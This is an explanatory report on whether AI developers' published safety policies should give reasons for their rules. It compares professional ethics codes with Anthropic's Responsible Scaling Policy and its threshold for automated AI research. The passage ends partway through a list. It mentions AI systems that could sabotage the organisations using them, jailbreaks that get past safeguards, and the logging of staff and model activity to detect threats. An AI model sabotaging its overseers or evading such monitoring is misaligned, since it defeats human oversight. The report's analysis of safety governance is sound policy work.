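# Whether published AI safety commitments should state their rationale as well as their rules

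## What it means for a safety commitment to state its reasons

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models, such as help with making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. This report calls all such documents "safety policies". They contain commitments, which are public statements that the developer will or will not do something, whether or not any law enforces them.

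Such policies date from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea and Anthropic published the first one. In May 2024, the UK government announced from a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had promised to publish their own (*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Twelve developers had published policies by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires large developers to have one.

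A safety commitment can include both a rule, which sets out what people must, may or must not do, and a rationale, which is the stated reason for the rule or for the whole document. A policy can function without rationales, and developers differ in how many they include. Whether they should include more matters because staff have to apply the rules under commercial pressure, often to models that did not exist when the rules were written.

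### How an if-then commitment works

Many central rules in safety policies are conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a foreign-policy think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay developing or deploying the model if it needs time to do so. X is a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the policy requires further measures. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as output filtering or protection against theft.

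The primer works through an example in which the threshold is a model whose coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its footnotes describe this person as college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and define a substantial chance as, say, above 10 percent. Once a model reaches the threshold, its developer must ensure that even determined users reliably fail to get this advice from it, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

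Developers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry, to test whether a model has reached the threshold, because they can't give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether anyone builds a weapon. A model that does badly on these tasks is probably a long way from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be close. A developer can therefore leave a buffer and bring in the safeguards when the tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near.

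If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards next year, while a sceptic expects to pay for some testing and little else. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made this argument but added in brackets "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" Every if-then commitment depends on that assumption, and stating it showed readers where a problem could arise. By February 2026 the assumption was in doubt. Anthropic (2026), explaining version 3.0 of its policy, reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take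 so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

### Five things a reason can be about

A request that a developer "give its reasons" is ambiguous, because a safety policy contains several decisions, and a good reason for one may not justify the others.

Some reasons explain why a company has a policy at all. Anthropic hoped that its policy would force the company to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and that competitors would copy it. Both are sensible reasons for having some policy, but they would support almost any strict one, so they don't explain why the policy contains the rules it does.

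The developer also has to choose which risks to cover. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives its reasons for choosing advice on making weapons in an appendix, separate from the rule. It argues that few people have the expertise to make such weapons, that few of those who do would want to, and that a model that could stand in for an expert would remove that limit for everyone else. It also concedes that tight controls on key materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make the weapons infeasible even with expert advice. This concession is useful because it identifies a change outside any AI model that would make the rule less urgent.

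Why the threshold should be 10 percent, and not 2 or 30, is a separate question. The primer offers its figure as an example and does not argue for it, which is reasonable in an illustration. A real policy with the same gap would leave staff unsure whether the company meant to err high or low. The companies at Seoul agreed that they should explain how they had decided on their thresholds, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text.

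A developer can also explain why it chose a particular safeguard. For example, it can explain that it guards the weights even though the model already refuses dangerous requests, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes it refuse. Staff who know this can see that improving the model's behavior does not justify weaker security.

Last, a developer can explain why it changed a rule, and the Seoul text calls for developers to explain such changes too. Policies can change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. A developer may also explain some changes in a revision but not others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures. Version 3.0 dropped that language,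 and Anthropic defended the change at length. Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the list of risks covered. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found no explanation for the removal in the new policy and had to guess at one.

### Where the reason sits

The location of a rationale matters as well as its content. A preamble rationale appears once and covers the whole document. A rule-level rationale explains one rule. A change rationale explains why a rule was changed or removed, and it often appears in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, published much of its case for version 3.0 in a separate post, which an employee who opens only the current policy may never see.

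A reason stated directly under a rule can still be as general as a preamble. "We do this to keep people safe," for example, would fit every other rule in the document equally well. One rough test is whether anybody could discover that the reason no longer holds. Unlike "to keep people safe," a rationale that names the assumption behind the rule passes this test.

A good rationale explains a rule's purpose. Lawyers have long distinguished the letter of a rule, which is the meaning of its words, from its purpose, which is what its drafters wanted it to achieve. The two usually agree, but they diverge when a case arises that the drafters did not anticipate, or when conditions change and following the words no longer produces the intended result.

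### One rule written three ways

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. No developer has published this rule. In its bare version it reads:

> No model is released until an outside team has tested its safeguards for 30 days.

Now suppose the company puts a preamble rationale at the head of the document, above this rule and twenty others:

> Our models may soon be capable of severe harm, and we want to find the weaknesses in our safeguards before anyone can exploit them.

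Or suppose it leaves out the preamble and attaches a rule-level rationale:

> We do not release a model until an outside team has tested its safeguards for 30 days. With our last three models, outside teams were still finding serious weaknesses in the fourth week and found none after it. We assume the next model will be no harder to test. We test before release because we cannot undo the harm if somebody else finds a weakness first.

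Suppose a company has committed to 30 days of testing before release, and staff are under pressure to cut it short. It is day 19, the testers have found nothing serious, and a competitor launches on Friday. The bare version of the rule leaves no room for argument, because 19 days is less than 30. But a manager who suspects that somebody picked 30 because it is a round number will not feel that she is asking for much when she asks for an exception. The preamble reminds her of the stakes without explaining why the remaining 11 days matter, and after 19 days of testing she can sincerely believe that the company has looked for weaknesses. Only the rule-level version explains that serious weaknesses have turned up in the fourth week of past testing, so 19 days without a serious finding is weak evidence that there are none.

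Stating the reason also gives her something to argue with. She might reply that this year's testers have twice the staff and have already tested more than earlier teams did in 28 days, and she might be right. The bare rule includes no reason for her to dispute. It is hard to predict by reasoning alone which version she would be more likely to follow on the Thursday night.

The company wants its engineers to start using the model next week, well before the public does. It is unclear whether the rule covers this, because "released" could mean released to the public or put to use by anybody outside the team that built the model. Staff who have only the bare version will be tempted to choose whichever reading suits the schedule. The preamble weakly suggests that the rule covers employees, since "anyone" includes a disgruntled engineer or a thief with an engineer's password, but it was probably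 not written with internal use in mind. The rule-level version replaces the argument over a word with a factual question, which is whether someone inside the company could use an undiscovered weakness to do harm that the company cannot undo. If so, the purpose covers internal release. If the engineers work in a closed and closely watched system, perhaps it does not.

That is progress, although two honest engineers could still disagree. Six more words in the rule would have settled it: "released to anyone, including our own employees". Developers face this question in practice. METR wrote in 2023 that a developer unable to prevent a model's use for bioweapons should not deploy it even internally, and California requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use. A rationale helps with cases the drafters missed, but they should still cover the obvious ones in the rule.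 A rationale also cannot replace a missing rule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found, for example, that developers' updated policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide.

The bare version gives staff no basis for deciding when to change the rule. They can look at what competitors do or wait until enough people complain. The preamble doesn't help either, because it would be just as true if the rule required three days or three hundred. With the rule-level version, staff can track the day on which testers find their last serious weakness. If the next team finds two on day 29, the assumption has failed and 30 days is probably too short. If testers find none after day ten in several models in a row, there is a case for shortening the period. If the company shortens it without such a record, outsiders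 who can see the test results can point that out. If the company keeps the results private, outsiders at least know which results to ask for.

All of this assumes the stated reason is the real one. The company might have chosen 30 days because that was the shortest contract the testing firm would sign, and only afterwards written the paragraph about the fourth week.

### Who reads these documents, and what stating reasons might do for them

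Staff read a safety policy to apply it. Anthropic says its own policy has made the importance of safeguards clear across a large and growing organisation.

Outsiders such as regulators, researchers, journalists and rival developers read a safety commitment to predict what the company will do and to check afterwards whether it did, but often they can't do either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' policies and found the commitments too vague to make company decisions easy to predict or to let a reader determine whether a company had kept its word. Outsiders can also misread a commitment that looks clear. Williams and Freund report that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause if its safeguards fell short, even though a footnote allowed the company to relax them if competitors did not meet similar standards. Explaining beside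 the main commitment that it assumed competitors would keep pace might have prevented some of their disappointment. The explanation would also have made the promise look weaker on the day of publication, which is one reason a company might prefer a footnote.

Sometimes the readers are AI models. They learn from a different kind of document, the model specification, in which a developer describes how its model should behave. Anthropic calls Claude's specification a constitution and uses it in training. Anthropic explained in *Claude's new constitution* that it had moved away from a list of standalone principles because models need to understand why it wants certain behaviour from them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives reasons even for the few things that Claude must never do.

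The case for stating reasons rests on three claims, one for each question about the invented rule. The first is that people who know why a rule exists will follow it more often when doing so is burdensome. The second is that readers who know a rule's purpose will handle unforeseen cases more as intended. Anthropic makes a version of this claim about its models, which it expects to generalise better from explanations than from bare instructions. The third is that a company that has written down its assumptions will revise its rules when those assumptions fail, and will find it harder to drop a rule merely because it has become inconvenient. All three claims are plausible but could be false. People may comply because someone is checking, whatever the stated reason. Staff may cite a rule's purpose mainly when they want to avoid doing what its wording requires. And a company with good writers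 can justify almost any change it has already decided to make.

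## How ethics codes give reasons for their rules

Two of those three claims date back at least to 1979, when a US government commission set out what doctors and scientists owe the people they experiment on. By then, professions had been writing codes of ethics for more than a century, and had faced much the same choice as AI developers do now. Some published little more than the rules, while others added explanations, official interpretations or decisions on individual cases.

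### The Belmont Report's case for principles

The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a set of standards for judging the doctors and scientists who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. It became the model for many later codes on medical research, which consisted of rules. In 1974 a new US law created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research and directed it to identify the ethical principles that should underlie such research. The Commission set out those principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979).

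The commissioners found that rules often failed to cover complex situations, sometimes conflicted, and were frequently hard to interpret or apply. They wrote that broader principles would provide a basis on which specific rules "may be formulated, criticized and interpreted". "Interpreted" matches the claim that readers who know a rule's purpose handle unforeseen cases better. "Criticized" comes close to the claim about revision, since people need to see what is wrong with a rule before they can improve it. The commissioners did not argue that researchers who knew the principles would obey the rules more often.

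The Belmont Report sets out three principles for research on human subjects. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own choices, and protecting those who are not. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the most benefit for the least risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. These principles respectively support the requirements that researchers obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits, and select subjects fairly.

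The discussion of consent shows how a principle can expose a weak rule. Most codes listed what researchers had to tell their subjects, such as the procedure and its risks, but a list does not settle how much to tell. One standard in medical practice was to tell people whatever practitioners in the field usually told them. The commissioners rejected this for research, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. Malpractice law required doctors to reveal what a reasonable person would wish to know before deciding on care. The commissioners doubted that this was enough either, since a research subject is essentially a volunteer who takes on risk without needing the treatment, and may want to know considerably more than a patient. They tentatively suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. Both older standards may have worked tolerably in ordinary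 medicine, but the commissioners could see why neither would transfer to research because they knew what consent was for.

A principle can also show that a rule is missing. The commissioners noted that until shortly before their report, people had not generally connected questions of justice with scientific research. Yet in the Tuskegee study, researchers had observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural black men and withheld effective treatment from them long after it became generally available. Once the commissioners asked who bore the burdens of research, they could propose rules for selecting subjects, such as choosing adults before children and not choosing people merely because they are easy to find or manipulate.

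The commissioners acknowledged that principles cannot settle every question. Respect for persons suggests that prisoners should not be denied the chance to volunteer for experiments. It also suggests protecting them, because prison conditions may subtly coerce them into accepting risks they would otherwise refuse. The commissioners called this a dilemma and left it unresolved.

Another limitation, which matters more for a safety policy, is that "respect for persons" is too general to go out of date. The commissioners' more specific remark, that research takes place where no common understanding exists, could go out of date. If a procedure became routine, the remark would no longer be true of it, and the case for a special standard of disclosure would weaken.

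### Four formats

The IEEE Code of Ethics, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the barest of the four codes compared here. It lists ten duties under three headings, and its opening sentence gives one reason for all of them, the importance of members' technologies "in affecting the quality of life throughout the world". This preamble rationale would support almost any list of decent behaviour. One duty is to avoid "real or perceived" conflicts of interest whenever possible, but the code doesn't explain why a perceived conflict matters, so an engineer who is sure her judgment is sound has to work that out herself.

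The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, puts an explanation under each of the 25 principles in its code. ACM (2018) describes these explanations as help in "understanding and applying" the principles. Some of them give reasons for the principle. Under "Respect privacy", for example, ACM points out that technology allows people to collect and exchange personal information quickly, cheaply and often without the knowledge of those affected. A reader could check whether this factual claim still holds.

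Much of the other explanatory text defines terms or adds duties. Under "Be fair and take action not to discriminate", ACM lists forms of prejudice that are explicit violations of the Code. A member who skips the explanations as background will therefore miss some of the rules. Including duties also makes the explanations harder to revise. ACM expected to make fairly frequent changes to the guidelines that accompanied its previous code, from 1992. That is easy when a guideline only explains a rule, but changing one that contains a duty amounts to changing the code.

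An explanation can also weaken the rule it accompanies. Principle 1.2 of the ACM Code of Ethics is "Avoid harm", but the text beneath it adds that when harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that it is ethically justified. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code of Ethics*, objected that this condones intentional harm too broadly and does not require those responsible to seek justification from anyone else.

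In a fictional case from ACM's booklet on the Code, a web host called Rogue Services shelters criminals' malware and ignores every request to remove it. A team of security companies and government organisations then writes a worm to destroy the malicious services. ACM's analysis treats the worm as consistent with the Code, provided that the team has tried other approaches and takes precautions to protect Rogue's innocent customers. That may well be right, and a literal ban on harm would have protected the criminals. But, as Becker complains, nothing under "Avoid harm" requires the team to get an outsider to agree that the harm is justified. The case resembles a real incident in which the company that connected the host McColo to the internet simply cut it off.

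The American Medical Association has tried to separate reasons from duties in its code of ethics. The code opens with nine short Principles of Medical Ethics, and most of the rest consists of opinions in which the AMA's Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs applies those principles to particular matters. By 2008 there were 220 opinions. Brotherton, Kao and Crigger, who all worked on ethics for the AMA, reported in *Professing the Values of Medicine* (2016) that doctors had trouble finding the guidance they needed, that the opinions were sometimes inconsistent, and that the value behind each one was hard to see because the opinions lacked a common structure. In 2016 the association adopted a revision with 161 opinions, the first comprehensive update in more than fifty years.

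Each opinion in the new version states the values at issue, then the situations in which it applies, then what physicians should do. The opinion on privacy first explains that privacy expresses respect for a patient's autonomy and that trust depends on it. It then distinguishes four kinds of privacy, covering a patient's body and space, personal data, choices and relationships. Finally, it lists duties, including telling patients about any significant infringement they would not otherwise notice. Each opinion also names the Principles it is based on, and when the AMA adopts a new opinion, it archives the council's full ethical analysis for readers to consult. Doctors can therefore read only the duties when they are in a hurry and look up as much of the reasoning as they want when a case is hard.

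The AMA also does not let doctors cite a rule's purpose to escape a "must", which the code's *Preface & Preamble* defines as a requirement that leaves no room for judgment. It defines "should" as a requirement that applies in most cases and "may" as permission under stated conditions. When doctors cannot follow guidance strictly as written, the AMA expects them to work out how best to serve the guidance's "goals and spirit". It is less clear whether the new format has helped doctors apply the code, since Brotherton, Kao and Crigger described the revision without measuring its effects.

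The American National Society of Professional Engineers gives few reasons in its code and relies on decisions about cases instead. The code contains six canons and a long list of more specific rules, nearly all with no explanation beyond a preamble about engineering's effect on the quality of life. In 1954 the society created a Board of Ethical Review, whose seven licensed members issue opinions on what the code means. According to the society's ethics guide (2021), these opinions have covered more than 500 situations, and an index lets engineers look up cases by section of the code. Engineers can see how a rule applies to facts like their own, which they could not learn from a general statement of purpose. But each opinion depends on the rules and laws in force when the board wrote it, and the society warns in *Board of Ethical Review Cases* that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be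 valid.

The fullest explanation in the NSPE Code is for the removal of a rule against competitive bidding, in which engineers compete for a job on price. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1978, a court order struck out the ban because it interfered with engineers' right under antitrust law to give prospective clients price information. The society printed this reason in the Code and added a statement to correct misunderstandings, clarifying, for example, that engineers could still refuse to bid and that clients did not have to ask for bids. Explaining the change also helps readers interpret the Code, because someone who knew only that the ban had been removed could easily have concluded that bidding was now compulsory.

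In another case, the society no longer knows its own reasons. In 1952 its directors adopted fifteen Rules of Ethical Conduct, six years after approving a set of canons. In its *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*, the society can only suppose that the rules supplemented the canons, because nobody said so explicitly.

| Code and format | Where the reason stands | Whether it binds | Who interprets the code |
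|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE: bare list | One clause in the opening sentence | No; only the duties bind | Members, and IEEE when it hears a complaint |
| ACM: principles with explanations | Under each principle, mixed with definitions and further duties | Partly; some explanations name violations | Members, with worked cases from ACM's ethics committee |
| AMA: principles with official opinions | At the start of each opinion, with a fuller analysis in the archive | Not by itself, but it guides physicians who cannot follow the words | The Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs |
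| NSPE: rules with case decisions | In the preamble, with interpretation in separate opinions on cases | The rules bind; old opinions may no longer be valid | The Board of Ethical Review |

### One duty in four codes

All four organisations ask their members to protect other people's information in some way, so this duty allows a direct comparison.

| Code | What members must do | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
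| IEEE | Protect the privacy of others; there is no separate duty of confidentiality | None |
| ACM | Protect confidential information, unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's regulations or the Code, and then disclose it only to the appropriate authorities | Little more than the observation that others often entrust professionals with such information |
| AMA | Protect patients' privacy in all settings to the greatest extent possible | Privacy expresses respect for patients' autonomy, and trust depends on it |
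| NSPE | Reveal nothing without the client's or employer's consent, except where the law or the Code authorises or requires it | None |

The ACM and NSPE rules are more precise than the AMA's, which helps in foreseeable conflicts. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge is unsafe and her client overrules her. If overruling her endangers life or property, another NSPE rule requires her to notify the client and any other appropriate authority, and the exception in the confidentiality rule allows her to. She doesn't need to know why confidentiality matters, because the drafters anticipated her problem and settled it in the text.

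Suppose the client went out of business ten years ago, and a university researcher asks the engineer for its old test data. NSPE's rule covers former clients, so she needs consent, but nobody is left to give it. If the rule is meant to protect a client's commercial interests, there may be nothing left to protect. If it is meant to reassure future clients that engineers keep secrets, she should probably still refuse. She can't tell from the rule which purpose it serves. Its place in the Code doesn't help much either, since one version appears under the heading of public safety, the value most likely to conflict with secrecy.

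A doctor with a similar question about a dead patient's records would have more guidance. If privacy is a prerequisite for trust, living patients who learn what happened to those records may confide less in their own doctors. That doesn't decide the case, because the researcher's work might save lives, but the doctor can see what she would be putting at risk and that a breach could do damage even when the patient can no longer object.

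### Corporate codes and the appeal to authority

Companies' own codes of ethics resemble safety policies more closely in one respect, since a company writes them for its own staff. Cressey and Moore (1983) analysed 119 such codes from the files of the Conference Board, a business research group. *An Analysis of Corporate Ethical Code Studies* (Stevens, 1994) summarises their findings. Nearly all the codes rested on some authority, such as "precepts, tenets, or principles", apparently to make the code legitimate. About three quarters contained information on compliance, and roughly half included a statement for employees to sign. The codes dealt mostly with behaviour that might reduce profits, and they mentioned conduct against the company more often than misconduct on its behalf.

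So by 1983 companies already normally justified their codes in some way. But an appeal to principle may show only that the company has a right to expect obedience, without explaining why a limit on gifts is $50 rather than $500. Sanderson and Varner, in another study that Stevens reviewed, found that the codes of 39 large companies consisted mainly of rules based on laws. "The law requires it" is a good reason to obey, but on its own it gives staff no guidance where no law applies. Stevens also noted that companies wrote codes partly as a legal defence, because courts can hold them responsible for what their employees do. For that purpose, a company needs to show that it told employees the rule, which it can do without giving the reason.

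In the 1920s, the National Confectioners Association of the United States disapproved of games of chance in candy packaging, arguing that they taught children to gamble, damaged their morals and threatened the industry's future. These are reasons for a specific rule, and at least one could in principle be tested by checking whether children who bought the candy gambled more. Evidence that the games were good for sales would have removed the concern for the industry but not the concern for children. Because the association stated both, its members could see that the rule did not depend on profit alone.

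### How far the comparison holds

Members of a profession write its ethics code largely for one another. ACM invited public comments on drafts of its 2018 Code, and its members agree to follow the result. A developer's managers write its safety policy, and the policy's central promises concern what the company itself will do. A noble-sounding preamble in a professional code mostly reflects well on the members who must live up to it, but in a safety policy it also reflects well on a company with products to sell. Outsiders therefore have more reason to ask whether the stated rationale was the real one.

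A profession's code also has a wider audience than a safety policy. It has to suit individuals who work for thousands of employers, which is one reason its rules tend to be general. NSPE says its code applies to "real persons" rather than to companies, because real persons do the work and set company policies. A safety policy covers one company and a few models, so the company can be far more specific and state the test result or the assumption about attackers on which a threshold depends. It therefore has less excuse than a professional society for offering only general principles.

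Enforcement is another difference. The AMA says that violating its code may justify action against a physician's membership in a medical society. IEEE can also sanction members, and it changed its procedures for doing so in 2021, according to The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021). Expulsion seems to be rare, at least at ACM. Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting of ACM's 2018 Code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the society had occasionally disciplined or expelled members under the previous code, but now preferred to talk with people and help them remedy any harm.

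Companies have more power over their staff than professional societies have over their members. In a survey that Stevens cites, 68 percent of firms had dismissed someone for violating the company's code. But when a company breaks its own safety policy, the penalty has to come from a regulator, a court or public opinion. A professional society might give reasons largely because it has few other ways to persuade its members, whereas a developer could order its staff to comply. The fact that explanations are common among professional societies is therefore weak evidence that a developer needs them to persuade its staff.

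The last difference is how often the documents are revised. The AMA went half a century between comprehensive updates, and ACM kept its 1992 code for 26 years, while Anthropic has revised its safety policy several times in about three years. Most of the reasons in the professional codes are moral ones, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, which still matters when a new drug appears. Many of the reasons behind a safety policy are facts about particular models and tests, which can stop being true within months. This makes it more important for developers to record their reasons, and they would also have to keep checking them.

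ACM intends its Code for all computing professionals, including those who work for AI developers, so some engineers are covered by both an ethics code and their employer's safety commitments. The Code requires them to follow their organisation's policies unless they have a compelling ethical justification not to. It says that a rule may be unethical if it "has an inadequate moral basis", and that professionals should challenge such rules, preferably through existing channels, before breaking them. An engineer who follows this guidance has to judge whether her employer's safety rules have a sound basis, and if the company has published only the rules, she has to guess what that basis is.

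## How AI developers' safety policies give reasons for their rules

An engineer at Anthropic can look up much of the basis for the company's safety rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, devotes a large part of its 21 pages to explanation. Anthropic has also recorded reasons for many of its changes to the policy, and in 2026 it let outside researchers check some of its reasoning against private data. The policy is therefore a good one to examine closely, including for what it leaves unexplained.

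### Reasons given and reasons missing

| What the reason is about | Reason Anthropic gives | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Having a policy | Public goals create a "forcing function" for work that commercial priorities might crowd out | Why these goals, since the reason would support almost any ambitious ones |
| Which risks to cover | Testing starts with AI research, which "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" | Why no threshold covers cyberattacks |
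| Where a threshold lies | The threshold for automated research should catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" | Why progress has to double, rather than triple or rise by half |
| Which safeguards to use | A fixed list of controls for future models is "overly rigid" | Whether the company's own planned safeguards would be enough |
| Why a rule changed | The changelog gives reasons for many changes | Why version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks |

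When a policy doesn't give the reason for an omission, staff may not know when to reconsider it. Anthropic's policy leaves out cyberattacks, and the company says only that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the omission odd but granted the argument that cyber risks are not catastrophic enough on their own. If that is Anthropic's reason, staff should reconsider the omission once a cyberattack could be catastrophic on its own, but a different reason would require them to watch for something else.

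In May 2025, Anthropic gave a much more specific reason for deciding that its standard security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer who sets out to steal a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model did not change the risk much. In July 2026, Anthropic cited its growth as one reason to show its most sensitive information to fewer staff. Anyone who reads both explanations can ask whether the number of employees who could steal a model is still small.

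### A threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic sets four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, and a third covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. The fourth covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

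For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It says that current models are probably strongest in that field, and that their abilities there are easier to assess. Faster AI research could also speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers would develop very quickly. From these reasons, staff can get some idea of when "for now" should end. If a model turned out to be better at robotics research than at AI research, for example, the first reason would no longer hold. Staff can also see that Anthropic made this choice partly for convenience, which they could not learn from the rule alone.

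Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of being competitive, or if AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration". For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

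"Twice the rate" is easy to misread, so Anthropic gives an example in a footnote. Suppose a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the developer would need roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold one.

In the same footnote, Anthropic warns that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not produce twice the pace. The company's own figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose AI tools allowed researchers to make two years' worth of improvements to algorithms in one year, while the company's supply of chips grew no faster than before. The yearly gain from algorithms would rise from threefold to ninefold, but the gain from computing power would remain threefold,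 for a combined gain of 27-fold. That is one and a half normal years of progress, still below the threshold, although the researchers would have doubled their own pace.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers found this unclear, so in April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant progress in overall capabilities, not productivity. The clarification did not explain why progress was the better measure. Someone could reasonably have preferred productivity, since a company might notice its researchers working faster well before it has a better model.

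Anthropic first stated the threshold's purpose in July, in the changelog at the back of version 3.4. It wrote that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. A productivity gain matters for this purpose only if it makes AI progress accelerate.

Anthropic then used the purpose to decide a difficult hypothetical case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools restore the old pace. Although the tools have doubled the rate of progress, Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because there could be a strong argument that progress will continue steadily rather than accelerate. That argument depends on other causes continuing to slow progress enough to offset the gains from AI. If the slowdown came from a chip shortage,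 for instance, the end of the shortage would be a reason to reassess.

This rationale is useful, but it is eleven pages away from the rule. Anthropic also doesn't explain why the acceleration has to be twofold, or why the cost of replacing its researchers may be five times the competitive level but not ten, although the Seoul commitments call for such explanations.

### How the threshold fared in use

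In February 2026, when an earlier version of the threshold applied, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that the threshold had been met, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August it published a Risk Report, one of its regular assessments of how dangerous its models are. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded in the Risk Report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

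METR had access to a private version of the report and, according to Zinner, calculated that the figures in it implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

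A figure of 1.97 falls below the rule's threshold of 2, but nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's wider study of Anthropic put the acceleration at roughly twofold, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. Someone who knows the rule's purpose can ignore the decimals and ask whether AI is now speeding up its own development in a way that will compound.

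Knowing the purpose doesn't tell her whether to err towards acting or waiting, though. If Anthropic chose two as a cautious figure, to leave itself time to prepare, then 1.97 is a reason to start preparing. If it chose two because it believed smaller accelerations were manageable, it could wait for better data. METR calls the line an "early warning threshold", which favours acting. But Anthropic says in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, so it evidently does not regard this one as the earliest possible warning. A sentence explaining why Anthropic chose two would have helped her decide.

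The wider study lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and drew on internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of this to AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the line.

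On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both can be true, because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling to meet the threshold.

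Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy why an expectation should count. Zinner's explanation is that by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind those models is already over, so a company that waited for the results would make its safety decisions too late. Anthropic made a similar point in its prospectus, telling investors that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". If it had put this explanation beside the rule in July, readers would have been less likely to assume that some existing model had to cross the threshold first.

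A threshold that depends on expectations is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who relied on either could have missed the decision and the reason for it.

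### What the company plans and what it recommends

Anthropic presents its thresholds in a three-column table. The left column describes a dangerous capability, the middle column what Anthropic plans to do about it, and the right column what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for all leading developers in the 2026 rewrite because it was unwilling to bind itself to safeguards that its competitors might ignore.

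For automated research, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- test systematically how Claude behaves, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
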